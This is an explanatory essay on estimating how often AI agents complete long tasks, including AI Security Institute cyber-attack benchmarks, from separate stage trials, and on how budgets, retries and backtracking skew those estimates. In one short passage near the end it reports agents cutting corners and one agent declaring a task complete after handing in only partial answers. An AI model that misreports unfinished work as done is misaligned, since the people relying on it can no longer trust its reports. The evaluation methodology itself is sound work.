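# Retries, backtracking and budgets when long AI tasks are tested stage by stage

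## Estimating success on a long task from separate stage tests

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. Agents now work on tasks that take hundreds of these steps, and evaluators want to know how often an agent would finish a given task. Even a very low success rate can matter. An agent that breaks into a company network once in 10,000 tries is still a worry, because somebody could run it 10,000 times.

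The obvious way to measure an agent's success rate is to have it attempt the whole task many times and count the successes. A full run is one such attempt, made from the real starting point and under one total budget. The budget may limit steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the agent succeeds with probability P, the expected number of full runs needed to see one success is 1/P. For a success rate of one in 10,000, that means about 10,000 full runs, and there is still a 37% chance of seeing no success in that many runs.

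Full runs are long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs of up to 100 million tokens each on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, published in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one 100-million-token test of this kind costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand such tests would cost roughly $850,000 or $12,000, with only one success expected in either case.

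### Stages, milestones and the chained estimate

Evaluators therefore divide the task into stages, each running from one milestone to the next. A milestone is a state they can check, such as having a stolen password that works. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps and 9 milestones, but evaluators use those milestones only to score how far a full run gets. Separate stage tests also start the agent partway through the task.

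A stage trial is a test of one stage alone, begun as if the earlier stages were done. It has a start state, meaning the environment, the files and the history that the agent finds when it begins, and a stage limit, meaning the tokens, steps, time or money that the trial may use. The evaluator runs many trials of each stage, works out each stage's success rate and multiplies the rates. The product, read as the success rate of a full run, is the chained estimate. With M1 for passing the first milestone, M2 for passing the second and so on, the formula is

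P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × ... × P(Mn | Mn-1)

where the upright bar means "given": P(M2 | M1) is the probability of passing the second milestone once the agent has passed the first.

Take four stages that the agent passes 10% of the time each. The product is one in 10,000. In 100 full runs the evaluator would almost certainly see no success and would learn next to nothing about the last stage, since only one run in 1,000 gets that far. In 100 trials of each stage, about ten succeed at every stage, and the product comes out with a standard error of about 64% of its value. That is crude, but it would take some 24,000 full runs to do as well. Højmark and colleagues prove the general point. With N trials per stage on one side and N full runs on the other, the chained estimate never has the larger variance, which follows from the inequality

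1/p1 + 1/p2 + ... + 1/pn − n + 1 ≤ 1/(p1 × p2 × ... × pn)

for stage success rates p1 to pn. The comparison is a fair one on cost, because one trial of every stage adds up to roughly the work of one complete task.

Risk modellers use the same product. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They calculate the probability of success as a product over the phases of the attack. If that product is half the true success rate, the estimate of expected harm is also half what it should be.

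*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions under which the formula is mathematically exact. The first is that each step's success rate is conditional, meaning that it is measured only among runs that passed the earlier steps. Suppose a coin toss decides both steps of a two-step task. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and so does the task, but the product of the two plain rates is 1/4. If step one succeeds on heads and step two on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds. The product of plain rates can therefore be too low or too high, and only the conditional rate for step two corrects it.

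The second condition is that no failed step is repaired later. Most capable agents retry failed commands and make a new plan after a wrong step, and Lin and colleagues say that an agent that does either does not meet this condition.

### Two kinds of start state

To measure a conditional rate, the evaluator has to start the agent where a successful earlier stage would have left it. Højmark and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, a person writes a correct solution to the earlier stages, and the trial begins where that solution ends. Phuong and colleagues, who proposed the milestone method earlier in 2024, used this approach. In the second, the evaluator saves states from runs in which the agent itself passed the previous milestone, and starts each trial from one of them, chosen at random.

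The human-written solution is always available, even when the agent has never passed the preceding stage. But it provides only one state, probably a tidy one, that the agent did not produce. The saved states reproduce the mixture of good and bad positions that full runs reach, as the formula requires. However, few are available after a hard stage, where the method is most needed. If four trials in 100 pass that stage, every later rate depends on those four states.

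Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, ask evaluators to declare four things about such a starting point: the state of the environment, the history available to the model, any information the setup reveals (even stating a stage's goal can be a hint), and the budget for that stage. They add that human-written states create a problem of their own, because an agent may solve stage two in a valid way that does not fit the reference solution from which stage three begins. The success rates measured for the two stages then do not describe any single run.

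The practical effect of the start state is hard to read from the published numbers. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, 304 bugs in all. The models solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug began from the reference fixes to the earlier ones, and in 17.0% when each began from the agent's own earlier fixes. The 20.0% is in effect a chained estimate with one trial per stage, and it was three points too high. The gap was much wider for individual bugs, with 58.9% solved from reference fixes and 36.5% from the agent's own. That gap is a worse guide to the error in a chained estimate, because the 36.5% includes bugs that the agent began after failing an earlier one. The chained formula excludes those bugs, since a run that has missed a required milestone has already failed.

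The limits in that study are also unclear. Jin and colleagues allowed 100 turns and 30 minutes "per instance", but they use "instance" for a single bug in one place and for a whole chain in another. Someone comparing the two figures would need to know whether the agent had one budget for the chain or a new one for each bug.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, found a larger gap on software projects. Agents scored above 80% when they attempted milestones separately from reference snapshots, but 38.03% at best when they worked through them in one continuous run. The scores give partial credit for tests fixed and subtract for tests broken, so they are not success rates, and multiplying them would not estimate the chance of completing the whole chain.

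### The test by Højmark and colleagues

Højmark and colleagues ran an early direct test of the method in 2024, using ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. Several were adapted from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The agent worked in a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and mathematics problems. The researchers picked tasks in which each part depends on the result of the previous one, a choice that favours the method. They tested GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have long since surpassed both.

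Each task had 100 full runs and 100 trials per milestone, and all used the same prompt. The prompt included instructions to submit intermediate results at set points. The agent passed a milestone if the value it submitted was correct. Trials of later stages started from saved states in which the agent had passed the previous milestone.

They then graded the same 100 full runs twice. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and for the final answer. Under the other grading, only the final answer counted. The table gives the results in per cent, and "upper end" means the upper end of the 97.5% confidence interval around the chained estimate.

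| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate (upper end) | Full runs, every milestone in order | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 (0.3) | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 (45.2) | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 (23.2) | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 (75.3) | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 (39.8) | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 (47.7) | 46 | 79 |
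| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 (84.4) | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 (32.8) | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 (64.9) | 58 | 91 |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 | 96 |

The chained estimate does well against the strict grading. It falls short by 1.7 percentage points on average, and only one task, the agent script, has a full-run rate outside the interval. That miss is due to a single successful run. If the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

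When only the final answer counts, the chained estimate is too low on all ten tasks, by 14 points on average, and seven of the ten full-run rates lie outside the interval. Two of the seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, miss it by less than the sampling error in the 100 full runs. The other five are well outside it. On the scavenger hunt, the estimate is half the full-run rate.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the milestones. A fixed sequence of checkpoints covers only some of the successful routes through a task, so the product measures success by the prescribed route only. Their example is a crossword, which can be filled in in any order. They expect the problem to be worse in realistic work, because a large codebase with several bugs may have no right one to fix first.

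This is surely part of the explanation. Both gradings use the same runs, so we can count how many it has to account for. Of the 1,000 full runs, 121 reached the right final answer without a correct submission at every milestone, and 88 of those came from three tasks: the scavenger hunt, freon volume and food sales. It would be surprising if the scavenger hunt had so many alternative routes, because the agent goes through folders and opens text files, each containing a puzzle whose answer leads to the next file. An agent might take another route by listing the folders and skipping a puzzle. It might also submit a wrong answer, fail to find the next file, work the puzzle again and carry on. That is a retry, another attempt at the same stage in the same run with the earlier failure still in view, and it has nothing to do with the order of the milestones.

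### The limits behind the result

According to the paper's appendix, a full run could use up to 30 messages, with at most 1,024 tokens in each response, and it failed if it used all its messages without solving the task. For the stage trials, the researchers saved the text of each trial and the number of messages left. A trial passed only if the answer was right and the messages had not run out. Saving that number implies that the next stage began with the messages left over from the previous ones. If so, the stages shared one budget of 30 messages, as in a full run.

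The good agreement under strict grading therefore came from stage trials that closely copied the full run. Each trial started from a state the agent had reached itself and counted the budget already used to get there, and the grading gave no credit for a right answer after a wrong submission. The result shows that multiplying the stage success rates works under these conditions. The experiment never gave each stage a fresh limit, so it doesn't show whether the multiplication works in that case.

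The design also could not separate the effect of the excluded routes from the effect of being able to use leftover budget on a second try. A stage trial ended when the agent submitted its answer, right or wrong, whereas an agent in a full run could use any remaining messages to recover from a mistake. Both kinds of success appear only in the final-answer column, and the paper does not say how many of the 121 runs involved each. Letting the stage trials continue after a wrong submission, until the messages ran out, would have helped to tell them apart. Repeating the full runs with 15 messages and with 60 would also have helped, since a smaller budget should reduce success through retries more than success through a shortcut. The paper's explanation is plausible, but it has not been tested against the main alternative.

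Most evaluators who start a stage from a human-written solution must choose a budget for it, which this experiment avoided. The agent used no messages to produce that solution, so there is no remaining budget to carry over. Suppose the real task has three stages and a budget of 30 messages. If each stage trial also gets 30, an agent that needs 25 messages per stage passes every trial but would never finish the task. If each trial gets 10, an agent that needs 4, 18 and 4 messages fails the second trial, even though it would finish the task with 4 messages left. The size of either error depends on how the number of messages needed varies from stage to stage and from run to run. Peng and colleagues warn of the first case, in which stages started separately get more search, checking or retrying in total than a continuous run would.

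What happens after a failed attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded when an agent fails every stage trial but will be allowed many attempts in real use. Ten failed trials at each of four milestones support the claim that the agent completes the whole task at most 1% of the time. This claim holds for up to 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only up to 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both limits assume that the agent's success rates from prepared states are at least as high as its rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Stage trials cannot check this assumption.

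Multiplying the stage success rates gives a valid estimate for a full run only if the stage limits correspond to limits in the full run. A full run has a single budget, and the agent can use more of it on a stage that turns out to be hard, on retrying after a failure, or on going back to repair a stage it had already passed.

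## What the budget of a run consists of

The run budget, B, is the most that an agent may spend on a full run. Each step has a cost, and the agent succeeds within budget if it finishes the task before the total cost exceeds B. An agent may finish early or give up, so it often spends much less than B. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, therefore distinguish the budget, which is the limit, from the cost, which is what the agent used.

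A budget also needs a rule for stopping. Nobody knows exactly what a request to the model will cost until the response arrives, so the software that runs the agent must estimate it. OpenAI, in *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), advises developers to reserve the maximum cost of the next response and to stop if the remaining money would not cover it. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, applied a similar rule in a bug-fixing experiment, reserving 512 tokens for each response. Under one of their limits, 1,532 tokens, the agent could start another attempt only while at least a third of its budget was left. A reserve of that size makes no difference in a run of several million tokens, but it can matter in a short stage trial, and an evaluator who splits a run into nine stages sets it aside nine times.

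Some runs have several budgets at once. In a warehouse simulation in *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to stay within separate limits on money, weeks and storage space. The outcome depends on which limit it reaches first, and this may differ from stage to stage.

### Steps, tokens, time and money

A step, or turn, is one request to the model and the command the model then runs. Steps are easy to count, but the model may write ten words in one step and ten thousand in the next. Output tokens measure what the model writes, while total tokens also include what it reads, which is a lot because the software usually resends the whole history with every request.

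Wall-clock time depends on the tools as well as the model. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that once an agent calls tools, a run's duration is no longer proportional to the number of tokens generated. An agent that starts a two-hour test suite uses two hours and perhaps fifty tokens. The cost in money depends on any tool fees and on the provider's prices, which are usually lower for text the model has recently read (cached input) than for new text.

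A small calculation shows why these units do not convert at a fixed rate. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of command output, so its history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. Step 1 costs 5,500 total tokens, step 2 costs 7,500 and step 60 costs 123,500. In general, n steps that follow m earlier ones cost

5,500 × n + 2,000 × (n × m + n(n − 1)/2)

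total tokens. The table compares ten steps in a fresh stage trial with ten steps late in a full run. The prices are illustrative: $5 per million tokens that the model reads for the first time, $0.50 for those it rereads and $25 for those it writes.

| Unit | Steps 1 to 10 of a fresh trial | Steps 51 to 60 of a full run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
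| Tokens, each counted once | 23,500 | 20,000 | 0.85 |
| Money | $0.30 | $0.79 | 2.6 |
| Total tokens | 145,000 | 1,145,000 | 7.9 |

A run's budget can count each token only once, and Anthropic uses a rule of this kind for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer's software resends the conversation with every request, but only new text reduces the budget.

The choice of unit can badly distort a stage limit. Suppose a full run used 1,145,000 total tokens on a ten-step stage, and an evaluator sets the stage limit at that figure. A fresh trial can take 31 steps with the same number of tokens, about three times as many as the stage took in the full run. Adding up the token counts of separate trials causes the opposite error. Six ten-step stages use 870,000 total tokens as six fresh trials but 3.87 million as one continuous run, so an evaluator who set B at 870,000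 would stop the full run before it was halfway through. The discrepancy disappears if each trial starts with the full run's history, because the agent then has to reread that history in the trial too.

The number of tokens an agent reads per step cannot grow forever, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Many agents replace their older history with a summary when it gets too long (compaction). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The agent in the example would reach that threshold after 63 steps. If the summary cut its history to 10,000 tokens, the agent would then read about 70,000 tokens per step on average, compared with 14,000 in the ten-step trial. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) argue from the same limit on context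 that total tokens and newly read tokens become roughly proportional over very long runs, but a short stage trial ends long before that point.

Real evaluations show similar mismatches. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert other evaluators' limits into total tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, limits of 50 and 250 turns came to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times the turns meant 34 times the tokens. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, limits of 10 minutes and 3.3 hours came to about 930,000 and 7.3 million tokens, so 20 times the time meant eight times the tokens. These ratios are rough because runs that ended before the longer limit would lower the larger token figures. Readers often can't make this conversion from published results. Of 61 sources the researchers checked, 42 gave no token limit and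 57 gave no turn limit.

### Success as a function of budget

The success curve gives the probability that the agent finishes the task within a given budget. A single stage also has a success curve, which gives the probability that the stage's completion cost is no greater than a given stage limit. The completion cost is the amount of budget the agent would use to finish the stage if nothing stopped it, and it is infinite if the agent would never finish.

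The steeper the curve, the more a badly chosen stage limit matters. Doubling the limit hardly changes the measured success rate where the curve is flat, but on a steep curve the changes multiply across stages. For example, if doubling the limit raises the success rate at each of four stages from 50% to 60%, the chained estimate rises from 6% to 13%.

McFadyen and colleagues measured these curves for whole tasks. They ran six models, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without, and could always submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain when the budget is raised from the largest that evaluators typically use to the larger one in the study. The ± figures show the spread across models. The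 last column rescales each gain to a tenfold increase in budget, assuming that success rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
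| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The smaller gain on TerminalBench does not show that extra budget fails to help with software, because the budget for TerminalBench grew by only 37%, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold. Per tenfold increase, TerminalBench falls between the two benchmarks with the large gains. That figure is extrapolated from a small increase, but the study also found that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This appears to conflict with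 the smaller TerminalBench gain only because the budget starts lower. The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the large gains, because the benchmark has only 12 tasks and each is worth eight points.

HealthBench is the only benchmark in the table with a plainly flat curve. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a further 600-fold increase added almost nothing.

AISI tested larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and success increased by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Each further gain of that size therefore costs an evaluator twice as much as the one before, although a single run remained affordable, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

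A budget can also be too small for any model to succeed. AISI estimates that the network attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 25 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model, including those that finish the attack with more. Long tasks are the most likely to have this problem, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. AISI estimates that the best models complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a person about two hours when the limit is 2.5 million tokens, and 80% of those that take about 14 hours when the limit is 50 million.

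### One long run, or a new run for each budget

An evaluator can plot success rate against token budget in two ways. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a large budget, recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer, and used that count to work out the results for all smaller budgets. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. The other way is to start new runs for each budget, which uses much more compute.

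According to a July 2026 note from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, the two methods give comparable results only if what the agent does depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to happen later. An agent that doesn't know its budget will use its first million tokens in the same way whether it has one million or ten, so the evaluator can cut a long run off at one million tokens and treat it as a short one. An agent that knows it has ten million may use the first million to read the code and have nothing to submit at that point. With a budget of one million, it might have tried a quick fix at once and succeeded. The curve from long runs would then be too low at small budgets. The note recommends telling agents their budget, but adds that the size of the effect is unclear in practice.

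The same condition applies to a stage trial. If the agent knows only the stage limit, it may rush a stage that it would have worked on for longer in a full run, or work at length on one that it would have had to keep short.

The two methods also differ in whether the curve can fall. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run with its best submission so far, which cannot get worse as the run continues. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, started new runs for each budget and scored the result at the end. They tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. If an agent tried to finish early, they told it to continue until it reached the budget. Accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. With a larger budget, agents got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly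 with a smaller one. Periodic summaries of the history, or advice from a stronger model, raised some scores, but accuracy still levelled off.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. As the history grows, it interferes with the agent's earlier reasoning, and each new run may also take a different route by chance. Chance can explain why single questions switch between right and wrong, but those switches should roughly cancel out in the average, so the first reason is needed to explain a sustained fall. The instruction to keep working probably made the decline steeper, because an agent that already had the right answer was not allowed to stop, as it is in most full runs. The effect also appears outside that setup. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored their runs without feedback by the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where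 models had found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the rates did not change.

Budgets in different units are also hard to compare directly. Li and colleagues define the budget as the length of the accumulated history, and for one model's search runs it ranged from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million tokens for expert questions. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the agent in the earlier example would have used about 4 million total tokens by the time its history reached 127,000.

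### Agents that know their budget

Whether METR's condition holds depends on how agents use information about their budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Without being told its budget, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.8 searches per question when allowed 30, and 14.2 when allowed 100. It stopped on its own and left most of the extra searches unused. The researchers then added a message after each tool call showing how many calls were left. With a limit of ten calls, the message raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the agent achieved with a limit of 100 and no message.

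Besides stating the budget, the message in that experiment gave guidelines for spending it and an instruction to make the best use of it, so the improvement may have come from the advice. Nabi and colleagues controlled for this with a placebo. They had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair 136 short Python programs, four times each. It succeeded in 73.5% of runs with practically no limit and in 53.5% with a limit of 1,532 tokens that the prompt did not mention. The rate was 57.9% when the prompt stated the limit and 60.7% when it contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, so stating the limit did not help. A running countdown made no clear difference either.

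This result applies narrowly, because 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts at a short program and left little to plan. It does show that the effects attributed to budget information in earlier comparisons without a placebo may have been ones that any extra sentence would have produced.

Training seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. Two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, struggled to succeed within it. After training that penalised exceeding the budget, they adjusted their use of resources to the stated budget and the difficulty of the task, even for budgets not seen in training. Such an agent would violate METR's condition, and its success curve from long runs could differ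 from the curve for separate budgets.

To plan how it uses its budget, an agent also has to estimate how much more it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four settings. They recorded runs without a budget constraint, replayed them to the same model turn by turn, and asked at each turn how much more the run would take. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In a full run, an agent with this bias will tend to use too much of the budget on an early stage and leave too little for later ones. Separate stage limits hide that mistake because every trial begins with a new allowance.

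Some agents err in the other direction by using too little of their budget. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens to turn its own abilities into a program that takes little compute to run. One agent handed in a partial set of answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent. Other agents in the study ran out of tokens, and some of them did substantially better when the researchers let them continue.

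Developers have since built budget information into their products. Many of Anthropic's recent models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2, can receive a running countdown of the tokens left for a task. Anthropic describes the countdown as advisory, meaning that the model uses it to pace its work but may occasionally overrun. The countdown normally restarts with each new user message, so an agent in a stage trial that begins with such a message would see a full budget, while an agent at the same point in a full run would see a partly used one. An evaluator can instead set the remaining amount directly to the figure the agent would have seen in the full run.

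## Separate stage limits compared with one shared budget

In the earlier example of a three-stage task with a budget of 30 messages, an agent that could finish the task failed when each stage was limited to 10 messages, and an agent that could not finish it passed when each stage was limited to 30.

Both errors come from the same source. Let T1 be the completion cost of stage 1, T2 that of stage 2, and so on up to Tn. A full run succeeds if

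T1 + T2 + ... + Tn ≤ B

A chain of stage trials instead tests whether T1 ≤ b1, T2 ≤ b2 and so on, where b1 to bn are the stage limits.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

If the stage limits b1, ..., bn add up to B, an agent that stays within every limit uses at most B in total, so the full run succeeds too. A full run can also succeed when one stage goes over its limit, as with the agent that needed 4, 18 and 4 messages. The chained estimate is therefore either too low or equal to the true rate.

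If every stage instead gets the whole budget B, every successful full run would pass all the trials, because a run that uses at most B in total can't use more than B in any one stage. Some failed runs would also pass, such as those of the agent that needed 25 messages for every stage, so this chained estimate is either equal to the full-run success rate or too high.

Write Fi(b) for the probability that stage i costs no more than b, which is the stage's success curve. The two results together are

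F1(b1) × ... × Fn(bn) ≤ P(T1 + ... + Tn ≤ B) ≤ F1(B) × ... × Fn(B)

where b1 to bn add up to B or less. If the limits add up to more than B but some of them are smaller than B, neither result applies and the estimate may err in either direction. An evaluator who picks a round number for every stage will often be in this position.

For two stages, the inequality is easy to see on a graph with the resources used in stage 1 on the horizontal axis and those used in stage 2 on the vertical axis. Successful full runs fall within a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (B, 0) and (0, B). Separate stage limits that add up to B form a rectangle inside the triangle, with one corner on the triangle's sloping side. Limits of B at both stages form a square that contains the whole triangle.

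### What the bounds assume

The proof assumes that a full run uses as much of the budget as its stages would use in separate trials, added together. This is often false when the budget counts total tokens, because an agent late in a full run rereads a long history. Every trial could pass within its share of B while the full run went far over B, so the lower bound fails. The upper bound still holds, because a stage that fits into B with a long history to reread will also fit without one. Shared work has the opposite effect. If an agent reads through a codebase in stage 1 and every later trial has to repeat that reading, the full run uses less than the sum of the trials. The lower bound then holds by a wider margin, but the upper bound could fail if a trial needed more than B on its own.

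The instructions can also change token spend. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the same software tasks raised token spend by 29.7%. A stage trial usually has to tell the agent what the stage is for, and may describe it more precisely than the full task does. If the less precise description raised token spend at every stage of a full run to 29.7% above its trial, the success rate on a task with four very hard stages would be lower by a factor of about 2.8.

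Both halves of the proof compare how much of the budget each stage uses within a single run, so they hold even if those amounts are related. Independence matters when the evaluator multiplies plain pass rates from unrelated trials, as in the earlier coin-toss example. If the agent tends to pass both stages in the same runs, the product can be too low even with full limits. It can be too high, even with limits that add up to B, if runs that use little of the budget on the first stage tend to use a lot on the second.

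Evaluators avoid this problem if they start each stage's trials from states saved during the AI's own runs, because the resulting success rates are conditional on the earlier stages. If they start from a state written by a human, they have to assume that success at a stage doesn't depend on how the AI completed the earlier ones.

The amount of budget needed for completion must also not depend on the agent's limit. An agent that adapts to its budget, like those Lamb and colleagues trained, breaks this condition, so either bound can fail. The lower bound could be too high if the agent tries a quick fix only under a tight limit, and the upper bound could be too low if it adopts an ambitious plan only under a generous limit.

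Finally, both bounds depend on solved stages staying solved. An agent may pass a milestone with a flawed solution and have to repair it two stages later. The full run then uses more of the budget than the separate trials combined, and the lower bound may fail. The upper bound may also fail if a stage is impossible from a bad start state but becomes possible once the agent goes back and changes that state.

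### Four stages with the same average cost

To see how large the errors are, we need a distribution for the costs. The simplest describes trial and error: however long the agent has already worked on a stage, it has the same chance of finishing it within the next thousand tokens. The completion cost then has an exponential distribution, and a stage with mean cost m passes a limit b with probability

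F(b) = 1 − e^(−b/m)

A limit equal to the mean gives a pass rate of 63%.

Suppose a task has four such stages with the same mean, and the run budget is 4 million tokens. Equal limits give each stage 1 million tokens, so the chained estimate is (1 − e^(−1M/m))^4. Full limits give each stage 4 million, so it is (1 − e^(−4M/m))^4. For the full run, let x be the budget divided by the mean cost of a stage. If the agent could always move on to another stage of the same kind, the number of stages it finished within the budget would follow a Poisson distribution with mean x. The full run succeeds if that number is at least four, which has probability

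1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

The table gives the results for three levels of difficulty. The last two columns show how far the chained estimates are from the full-run rate.

| Mean cost per stage | Equal limits (1M each) | Shared budget (4M) | Full limits (4M each) | Equal limits too low by a factor of | Full limits too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.160 | 0.567 | 0.929 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
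| 10M | 0.00008 | 0.00078 | 0.0118 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 100M | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000024 | 10.5 | 23 |

On the easiest task, the agent succeeds in more than half of its full runs. An evaluator using equal limits would report 16%, and one using full limits would report 93%. On the task with a mean of 10 million, the true rate is about one in 1,300. Equal limits would give one in 12,000 and full limits one in 85, a 144-fold difference.

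Equal limits are too low because unused tokens don't carry over between separate trials. Token use per stage is exponentially distributed, so it varies a lot, and a run of four stages will usually include at least one that needs more than the average. In a full run, the agent can finish that stage with tokens it saved on the others.

More stages make this worse, even on tasks that the agent nearly always completes. Suppose a task has 20 stages that use an average of 1 million tokens each, and the run budget is 30 million. The full run succeeds 98% of the time, because short stages largely offset long ones and the budget is 50% above the average total. If an evaluator instead limits each stage to an equal share of 1.5 million tokens, the pass rate is 78% per stage. Multiplying the pass rates of all 20 stages gives an estimated success rate of about 0.6% for the full run.

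### When success is rare

Evaluators most need the chained estimate when success is too rare to observe directly. At such low success rates, the errors in the exponential example approach fixed values that depend only on the number of stages.

If a limit b is small compared with the mean cost m, the pass rate 1 − e^(−b/m) is very close to b/m. For stages with means m1 to mn, equal limits therefore give a product of about

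(B/n)^n / (m1 × m2 × ... × mn)

and full limits give about

B^n / (m1 × m2 × ... × mn)

The rate for a full run lies between them, and a thought experiment shows where. Imagine that the agent could work on all n stages at once, each with its own copy of the whole budget. The probability of finishing them all is the full-limits product. When the stages are very hard, each one that does finish is about equally likely to do so at any point between 0 and B. In a real run, stage 2 cannot begin until stage 1 is done, so the finishing points have to come in the right order. There are n! possible orders (n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n), all equally likely, and only one of them is right. The full-run rate is therefore the full-limits product divided by n!, or

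B^n / (n! × m1 × m2 × ... × mn)

The means and the budget cancel in the ratios of these expressions. With n stages, full limits overstate the success rate by a factor of n!, and equal limits understate it by a factor of n^n/n!. For four stages these factors are 24 and about 10.7, and the last row of the table is close to both.

The same formulas appear in research on the evolution of life, which also has a series of stages and a single deadline. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) modelled the path to intelligent life as n unlikely steps that all had to happen while the Sun could still support life. For simplicity, Carter treated the steps as independent events that could happen in any order, each with the whole period available, so his formula is the one for full limits at every stage. He noted that the probability is still proportional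 to the n-th power of the available time if the steps have to come in order. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) added that requiring a fixed order changes the result by a constant factor, which he described as of order unity. For the six steps he favoured, that factor is 6!, or 720. It cancels out of the timing of the steps, which was the subject of his argument, but it matters a great deal to an evaluator who wants the probability itself.

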